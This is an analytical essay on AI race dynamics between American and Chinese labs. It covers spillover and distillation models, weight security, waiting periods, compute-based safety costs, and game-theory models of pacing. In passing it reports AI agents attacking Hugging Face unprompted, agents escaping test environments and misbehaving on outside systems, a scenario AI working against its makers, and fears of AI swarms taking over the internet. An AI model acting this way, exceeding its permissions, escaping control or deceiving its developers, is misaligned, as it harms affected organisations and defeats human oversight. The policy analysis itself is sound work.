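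If every project hoards all its ideas, the gap in ideas grows as research accelerates, and the lead in time stays the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, followers also get most of the acceleration, and the lead in time shrinks a lot. Hoarding can preserve a long lead only if the leader produces a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

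Hoarding has drawbacks too. A company that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue that would pay for the next one. If it also hides how good its models are, rivals may overestimate its lead, as Americans did with Soviet missiles. A leader can partly avoid this by publishing its test results while keeping its methods secret.

### Theft and security

Withholding secrets does not protect a lead from a rival who can steal them. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China would have a clear path to competing unless American labs drastically improved their security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published the same year by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The levels range from one that stops amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states.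 RAND judged that no company could reach the highest level without years of work and help from government.

Companies have made some progress since. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Anthropic did not claim that these protections would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has since made AI security a national security requirement and mentions distillation, according to *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, a summary by the security vendor HiddenLayer.

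The AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 that American companies were still far from secure against attacks by states, and Parrack agreed in October that they were not on track to be. Parrack said the American lead would be "functionally illusory" if China could take much of it overnight.

Distillation needs different defences because the company has to let customers use the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding the offenders among ordinary users would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Sharing information would make it easier for companies to find them, but Just Security says uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they share.

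### A model of linked speeds

A simple model shows how spillover links the two sides' speeds. Measure progress in months of full-speed frontier progress, so that a leader going as fast as it can advances by 1 each month. The leader's speed is a, and its lead over the follower is the gap, G. The follower advances at a speed s through its own work. It also gets kG from spillover, because a follower further behind has more to learn. (This k is not the response ratio used earlier.)

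follower's speed = s + kG

monthly change in the gap = a − s − kG

The gap stops changing when both sides move at the same speed, which happens at G = (a − s)/k. For example, if s = 0.4, k = 0.1 and the leader goes at full speed, the gap settles at 6 months. The follower then gets 0.4 from its own work and 0.6 from spillover, which together match the leader's speed.

If the leader slows to 0.7, the gap settles at 3 months rather than zero, because the follower has less to learn from and also slows to 0.7. If better security halves k, both gaps double.

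| Leader's speed | Settled gap with k = 0.1 | Settled gap with k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 3 months | 6 months |

A leader that slowed by 30% and halved spillover at the same moment would keep its six-month lead throughout.

The gap takes a long time to settle. A year after the leader slows to 0.7 with k unchanged, the gap is still 3.9 months. The follower makes 10.5 months of progress that year instead of 12, so a 30% cut in the leader's speed slows the follower by only about 13%. Better security also widens the gap gradually. If the leader stays at full speed and halves k, the gap grows from 6 months to 8.7 after one year and 10.2 after two.

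In a full pause, a is zero, and the gap after t months is 10e^(−0.1t) − 4. It reaches zero after about 9.2 months. A follower that kept its initial speed of 1 would catch up in 6 months, so the leader gains about three months because the follower slows from 1 to 0.4 as the gap closes.

Stealing the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once. If the follower could run the stolen model and the leader continued at full speed, the lead would be back to 4.2 months after a year.

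### Would an American slowdown slow China?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. We can use the model to infer China's own speed, s, from these two estimates. If the gap, G, has settled while the leader races at full speed, k equals (1 − s)/G, and the follower catches up G × ln(1/s)/(1 − s) months into a full pause.

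For a six-month lead to last a year, s has to be about 0.2, meaning that Chinese labs with nothing left to copy would advance at a fifth of their present speed. With an eight-month lead, s would be about 0.4, which seems plausible. With a four-month lead, it would have to be 0.06, which is hard to believe of labs that invent their own training methods. So the estimate of a year makes most sense if the true lead is near the top of the project's range.

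Chhabra's estimate gives a rough idea of how much distillation contributes. In the model, ending distillation lengthens a lead of six to nine months to 18 months only if it removes half to two-thirds of all spillover. If s is 0.4, distillation would then provide 30 to 40% of the follower's present speed. If the Zyphra researcher is right instead, s is close to 1 and an American pause would hardly slow China.

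*America First*, an essay on unilateral pacing, points out a tension between two common claims, that Chinese labs progress by copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. Both can be true, since a follower that runs out of things to copy may still progress, only more slowly. But the more someone believes the first claim, the less they should worry about the second. The essay suggests measuring what proportion of each new foreign model's capability comes from public American models.

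The claim that pacing slows China fails if Chinese labs can make most of their progress alone. Suppose s is 0.8 and the gap is again 6 months. A full pause would use up the lead in 6.7 months, hardly longer than against a completely independent follower. Slowing to 0.7 would use it up in about 33 months, because the follower's own speed is higher than the leader's. A leader can keep a slower pace indefinitely without losing its lead only if that pace is faster than s. During the slowdown, s could rise if Chinese labs hired more experts or used their own models to speed up research.

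It also fails, for a while, if the follower has a stock of the leader's results that it hasn't used yet. During a pause in training, the leader's existing models can stay on sale, and rivals can still use its published papers. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would have companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which would give followers plenty of opportunity to distill their models. Another of its proposals would have companies publish most of their safety research, some of which would probably help with capabilities too. If the stock were large enough to keep the follower at full speed for three months, the pause in the main example would last 8.6 months instead of 9.2. If the stock covered everything the leader had done, the pause would last 6 months.

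The project also makes the stronger claim that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI becomes superhuman. With the numbers in the table, that requires cutting spillover by more than half. Blocking distillation might be enough if Chhabra is right. The case is stronger if a racing leader is likely to have its weights stolen at the critical moment, because it would then have no lead.

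## How much of its lead does a leader give up by slowing down for safety?

Spending a lead means using the time or resources it provides to make AI safer, and accepting a smaller lead as a result. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it at the most dangerous moment, for example by putting more work into alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). He warned that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety.

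*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a leader choosing whether to slow down for safety. An American company about two months ahead of its Chinese rival finds signs that its best AI is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, it shuts the suspect system down, goes back to an older one, and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. The two-month lead is not enough to do this without extra compute, which the company gets because the US government makes other American companies sell it most of theirs.

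By September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading company, was making a similar case in public. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He believed they could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He considered this urgent because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

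Amodei hoped that coordination would let companies slow down without losing their commercial position or the American lead. Companies that all slow down equally keep their places relative to one another, but the American lead shrinks unless China slows down too or something else holds China back. In the November sequel, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

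### What the companies slowed in 2026

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic had also delayed fully deploying a frontier model internally.

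Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it may get longer.

The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Pausing releases reduces revenue but need not slow research, because the company can keep using its new models itself. The pause could also lengthen the company's lead in capability, because it gives followers no new models to distil.

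OpenAI's slowdowns were mostly responses to problems. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The 11-day pause over a model's internet access began in September, and OpenAI cancelled a release the same month. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

### Six weeks or three days?

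Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

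Both can be right, because a slowdown involves three separate quantities:

- the delay to dangerous capabilities, which is how much later such systems exist
- the lead given up, which is how much closer the follower gets
- the time gained for safety work, which is how much longer people have to prepare

Anthropic gained at least six weeks to secure and align one model. This delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continued. A training run that starts six weeks late can use the better methods developed in the meantime, so the company need not end up six weeks behind.

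Anthropic was 5 points ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in November, and the frontier has been rising by about 2 points a month. Anthropic would give up almost 3 of its 5 points if it lost six full weeks of progress, and about 0.2 if it lost only two or three days. The lead given up falls somewhere between these figures.

A company that slows down alone can also gain much more safety time for itself than for everyone else. Suppose a leader is one month ahead and delays its dangerous system by three months, while the follower keeps its schedule. The leader has three more months to prepare, but the follower now finishes first, and the first dangerous system arrives only one month later. If both companies delay by three months, the first dangerous system arrives three months later and the leader keeps its one-month lead.

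Extra time improves safety only if people spend it on safety work. Constantin reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities research to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. A hundred people working for six weeks do between 11 and 12 person-years of work. Anthropic could have moved them without a delay, but it would then have had less time to apply their findings to the next model.

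### How waiting periods slow AI research

Waiting periods are meant to keep each new AI model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Lifland estimated their effect on two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

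| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months* | about 3.5–5 months* | 126 days |

\* Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For example, suppose each new model doubles the speed of research and the next one takes four months to build at today's speed. The first new model arrives after four months, the second after two more and the third after one more, for a total of seven months.

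Now add a wait of half a month. After the first new model arrives, the company works at the old speed for half a month before it can use it, so the second takes 2.25 months instead of 2. The third takes 1.25 months instead of 1. The total is seven and a half months. Each wait has cost only half its own length, but the company has to wait again after every model, and the costs add up. In general:

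delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If each new model made research only 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set the leader back little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore slow the leader only slightly while AI contributes little to AI research, and slow it more as AI contributes more. Amodei compared them to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from escalating.

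Lifland's estimates generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, which leaves room to argue about which models count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version in which a developer files a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that model only for safety testing, but training could continue. Blocking training too would let improved methods pile up unused, and the next permitted run might produce a sudden jump.

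All these numbers come from versions of one organisation's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They had moved their forecasts earlier after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

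But ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in a model based on theirs, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. In ronbodkin's version, AI improves slowly at judging whether a better test result will be useful in practice, because that is hard to check. The 20-month shift is four times the longest delay in the table, so the estimates are better for comparing measures than for predicting when anything will happen.

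### The price in lead over China

Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimate, if every American lab adopted a 14-day wait and China's schedule didn't change, the United States would lose four weeks by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. That is 10 to 15% of the lead Wang describes. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about 40% to 80% of it. Measured against the three- or four-month lag of the best open-weight models, the longer wait could use up the whole lead.

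The true cost should be smaller if Chinese labs slow down when they have less to copy.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He was less convinced by Amodei's argument for being in front, which implies that a company that gives up its lead also loses some influence over its rivals' safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than leading, so the lost influence is probably a minor part of what a leader loses by slowing down.

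### Safety rules that cost compute instead of time

Many safety measures require money and computing power but don't delay development. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated their effect on the American lead using bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, not punish whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

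Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs said that staff, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. Future rules, such as requirements for outside audits and for chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

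If training costs 2% more, a tenfold compute advantage falls to 10/1.02, or about 9.8. We can convert this to time with the blog's estimate that tenfold compute is worth one to two years, assuming that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time:

share of the lead lost = log(1.02) / log(10) = 0.0086

Multiplied by one to two years, that is three to six days.

Heavier rules would shorten the lead more. Alexander considers the case where his estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulate. One rule that added 10% to the cost of training would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 days. Ten of them would multiply that cost by about 2.6, cut the compute advantage to 3.9 and shorten the lead by five to ten months. That is similar to the loss from selling China large numbers of advanced chips, which Alexander thinks is a much more serious threat to the lead than any safety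 rule legislators were considering.

Safety rules could even lengthen a lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would keep Chinese spies from stealing the weights as well as keep dangerous AI from escaping. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much harsher ones. Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody yet knows whether safety rules help or hurt the American position.

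This method doesn't count time spent waiting. A 14-day waiting period uses hardly any compute, but Lifland estimates that it delays major milestones by two to four weeks.

### Matching China with under a third of the compute

Parrack's calculation allows for a much larger sacrifice. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when both have equally capable AI.

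At equal capability, the American lab could therefore match its counterpart's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its own compute and use the other 71% for safety, security and serving customers.

| Share of the American lab's compute used for research | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Research speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |

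The equal-capability condition matters because better AI speeds up research. The table describes a lab that has already used up its lead and wants to avoid falling behind. A lab still ahead could match the Chinese lab with less than 29%, and one that had fallen behind would need more.

Parrack suggests that American labs could use twice as much research compute as Chinese ones and widen their lead while using the rest for safety, but spillover makes that harder. In the earlier model of spillover, with Parrack's speeds and a settled lead of six months, the lead shrinks towards just under three months if the American labs cut their research compute to 57%. If they only match Chinese research compute, it shrinks towards zero, halving in about nine months. The American labs would also have to slow down together, since Anthropic has no such compute advantage over OpenAI.

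Parrack also points out that compute is useful even without a lead in capability. With models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several cyber defenders for every Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China used half a unit for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. This is a strong argument against fears of ordinary economic or military competition, but a weaker one against the fear that a slightly better system could quickly become so much better that the number of AI workers would stop mattering.

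### When the compute advantage might fail

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. Suppose China has four equally large labs, each with 1 unit of compute, and the biggest American lab has 3.5. If Beijing merged the four, the combined lab would have 4 units and do research slightly faster than the American one, which would have nothing to spare for safety if it wanted to keep up. If the American labs pooled their compute too, they would have nine times as much as China and could match its research with 11% of their total. They would need the government's help to do this, since antitrust law discourages competitors from combining.

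Export controls could also fail. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2, 2026 note, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If weaker controls cut the American lab's compute advantage from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold, matching its Chinese counterpart would take 67% of its compute instead of 29%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, so the leader should lose less of its lead by slowing down then than in the 2030s.

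A leader might also slow down so much that it can't regain its lead. Whether it could recover depends on how much AI speeds up research. An American lab whose compute makes it 1.9 times as fast as a rival can overtake that rival even if the rival has better AI, as long as the better AI multiplies the rival's research speed by less than 1.9. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 in late 2026. Even a Chinese lab with all of that speedup would be slightly slower than an American lab with none.

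That margin won't last if AI speeds up research fivefold or tenfold. A rival one model generation ahead could then be much more than 1.9 times as fast, and the leader might never catch up. By this reasoning, slowing down early puts a lead at the least risk. But Amodei's point about 2023 suggests that safety researchers learn more from later, more capable models, so an early slowdown may not be the most useful.

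wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries that a pause would frighten investors and that the momentum behind AI would be hard to restart. This is a more serious problem for a complete halt than for the measures of 2026. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, although a single morning's trading proves little. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, would have companies respond to risky research by moving people and compute either to safety or to new applications of existing AI. Companies that did the latter would still be earning money from their customers, and investors would have less reason to leave.

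### Setbacks avoided, and time wasted

A slower schedule might set the leader back less than it seems, because hurried companies lose time too. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, nearly as long as the four weeks that a 14-day waiting period would add over a whole takeoff. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. Parrack argues that a steadier pace could be as fast as rushing, or even faster, if it avoids such trouble.

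Suppose a slower schedule always delays the leader by four weeks, and a serious setback delays it by twelve. The slower schedule then breaks even if it cuts the chance of a setback by 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to 17%. That is a large reduction for a modest slowdown to achieve. Nobody has shown that a few more weeks would have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environments, and the pauses probably delayed OpenAI's research by less than 25 days, just as Anthropic's six weeks shrink to a few days in Lifland's model. Avoiding setbacks can offset some of the time lost to pacing, but a planner shouldn't count on it to offset all of it.

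Companies may also waste the time a slowdown gives them. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count reflects effort, but it does not establish whether a determined government could still steal the company's model weights. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could check that.

### Months of lead and years of work

The hardest objection to answer is that a lead of months is too short for the safety work some researchers think necessary. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about four months, and they conclude that his current proposals would not reach his own target. If the delay kept growing linearly with the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months after each model. The AI Futures Project has suggested an even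 stricter rule, that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research.

By Wang's estimate, a one-year delay is also longer than the American lead. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be long enough, but the United States doesn't have it yet. Lifland thinks aligning superintelligent AI needs many years of work, and doubts that researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to do it, even if AI does much of the research.

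In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence will probably arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that in many possible futures, avoiding catastrophe will require aggressive pacing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait is very short by that standard, though Lifland values it partly as practice for longer waits.

A few months might still be enough to secure a model's weights or to discover that a particular system is deceiving its makers, even if they are too short to solve alignment in general. How much risk they remove depends on how hard alignment is, and Amodei and Lifland disagree more about that than about the length of the lead.

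## What lead results when both sides choose their speed?

To estimate what it would lose by slowing down, a leader has to assume something about the follower's speed, and the follower has to guess the leader's. Game theorists look for an equilibrium in such situations, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The first formal models of AI races found equilibria for how careful each side would be, but they took the capability gap as given.

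### Races in which nobody chooses the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team starts with a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

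When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level. In this model, a larger gap is therefore never more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.4 lowers the chance to 50%, and with a gap of 0.8 or more the leader takes every precaution.

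*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker and safer one. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win with, the follower waits and a gap is safer than a tie. But a follower that hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with its current technology will risk deploying it. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the world is safer if the follower catches up.

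Even with a fixed gap, theorists disagree about whether a large lead is safe. In both models, a side can respond to the gap by being more or less careful, but it can't change how fast anyone learns. Capability is random in the first model, and in the second, each state has the same chance of advancing in every round, whatever it does.

### Followers who give up

In economists' models of patent races, firms choose how hard to work, so the gap between them changes. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. The follower has more work left and a smaller chance of the prize, so it gains less from another month of effort. It cuts back and tends to fall further behind, which economists call the discouragement effect. In some models without luck, the slightest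 advantage for one firm makes the other drop out at once.

If two equally able firms start one step apart, one can therefore end up with a monopoly while the other is shut out of the market. The gap at the start is a poor predictor of the gap at the end.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) studies industries in which a follower has to catch up with the best technology before it can compete for the lead. Firms that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because they compete fiercely until one gets ahead. Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, since it keeps making firms level again, but too much slows it. If AI companies behave similarly, distillation that brings followers closer could also make the leaders go faster.

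Laboratory tests give the discouragement effect mixed support. In a patent-race experiment with almost the same title as Harris and Vickers's *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and races did not drift towards monopoly as the gap widened. In Kassab and Xie (2025), players tried hardest when tied and leaders tried harder than followers, which is closer to the theory. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game, by contrast, there was weak evidence that falling behind made players take more risks.

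In these patent races, the worst outcome for a firm is losing the prize. An AI race may also end in a disaster that harms the winner, which gives the leader a reason to slow down that is missing from patent models.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei's first call to pace the frontier, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* combined both features in one model. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so racing for half a unit of time adds 0.5.

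A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters happen, called the hazard, depends on how far the firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. Pausing above the threshold therefore doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until the threshold catches up.

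Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is greater than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains one unit of capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4. If its rival gains one unit, its profit falls to 37% of what it was. If both gain one unit, both firms' profits grow 2.7-fold. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm's only reasons to go slower than it can are the risk of disaster and the way its rival may respond.

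Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses from a disaster. They note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about everyone else's losses. They wrote the model for companies but think it may apply to the United States and China too.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

The danger in a race can grow over time, which makes it hard to compare with a single cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, with the firms starting level at the safety threshold, worth exactly as much to them as the real race with its changing risk.

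They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the threshold advance along it at speed g, and a firm that is behind races until it catches up.

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

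The lower cutoff comes from comparing two level firms that race with two that pace. Racing makes each firm faster by 1 − g. When both advance together, profits grow by α − β for each unit of capability, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits. If the effective hazard is lower than that, both firms prefer to race despite the risk and would gain nothing from an agreement.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress does the same damage whether or not the firm slows down, so the firm considers only its own growth, and it loses (1 − g)α by slowing down. Because this loss is larger, it takes a larger hazard to justify slowing down.

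Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. This is the trust dilemma that some researchers see between the United States and China. The width of the range is (1 − g)β, where β measures how much one firm's progress hurts the other. The more of its rival's business a firm can take by advancing, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on expectations.

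Faster safety progress favours pacing, and so do higher risk and more patient firms. For example, let α = 2, β = 1, and let the hazard be 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. If g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. If g rises to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Better funding for safety research could therefore end a race without a signed agreement. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

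### Racing first, then waiting

Fudenberg and Koh show that a leader facing a rival that follows the pacing pattern does best to race to a certain distance above the threshold, then stop until either safety or the rival catches up.

If safety catches up with the leader before the follower does, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g while the follower closes the rest of the gap. If the follower catches up first, both firms pause until safety reaches them. Either way, they end up level and advance together from then on.

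The leader may race before stopping because its lead brings extra profit and the risk is still small just above the threshold. It may also do best to stop where it already is. If safety is far behind, there may be no best stopping point, and the leader races forever because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth and with the danger still present.

### One starting gap, two outcomes

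Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10.

If the firms follow the pacing pattern, the leader advances at a speed of 0.5 and the follower at 1. The gap closes after 0.2 units of time, when both reach a capability of 0.30. They then pace along the threshold forever, with no lead and no risk. If they follow the racing pattern, both go at full speed and the lead stays at 0.10 until a disaster ends the game.

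A leader that slows down when its rival always races gets only a short safe period. The rival draws level, the race resumes, and the leader has lost its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh value slowing down against such a rival at 0.3396 and racing from the start at 0.3448, measured as the leader's expected future profits, discounted to the present, for each unit of its initial profit rate. Their formulas also give the value of slowing down if the rival will pace once it is level.

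| Leader's choice | Rival will pace once level | Rival will always race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

The lead is 0.10 in all four cells, so the leader can't choose its speed from the size of the lead alone. Slowing down gains about 7% if the rival will hold back once it has caught up, and loses about 1.5% if it won't. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will hold back is more than about 17%.

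In both patterns, a follower races while it is behind, so its present speed is no evidence of what it will do when it catches up. Chinese labs are now going as fast as they can, but if the model is right, American labs can infer little from this about whether China would pace itself once it caught up.

A larger lead can make slowing down less attractive. Suppose a leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.30 instead of 0.10. The follower needs 0.6 units of time to draw level, and the benefits of joint restraint don't begin until then. Even if the follower is willing to pace, the leader gets 0.3444 from slowing down at once, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing. A typical strategy map would assign pacing to the larger lead and racing to the smaller one, the reverse of the leader's best choices here.

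This reversal depends on the follower's determination to catch up. If the follower agreed to pace from where it stood, the leader could advance along the threshold with its lead intact, an outcome worth 0.4 to the leader whatever the size of the lead. But the follower would have to accept permanent second place, which Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse. *The IAEA Solution* models rivals bargaining over a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of gap.

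### Hidden progress

Firms that start level at the threshold can also use a threat to keep each other pacing. Both advance at speed g, and if either goes faster, the other races forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible and sustains pacing whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as racing. But a firm can respond only to what it sees, and AI companies can keep their best models private for months.

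Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and rivals see nothing until deployment. A firm can therefore race in secret for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone reacts. Firms won't pace, however short the lag, if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, but they can pace, however long the lag, if it is at or above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs and always stays below the upper one, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

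With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.61. In that time a cheat could have built a secret lead of 0.30, three times the leader's advantage in the worked example. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to evaluators from an organisation such as METR who work inside the company. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators would help for this reason even if they never found a safety problem.

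Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both.

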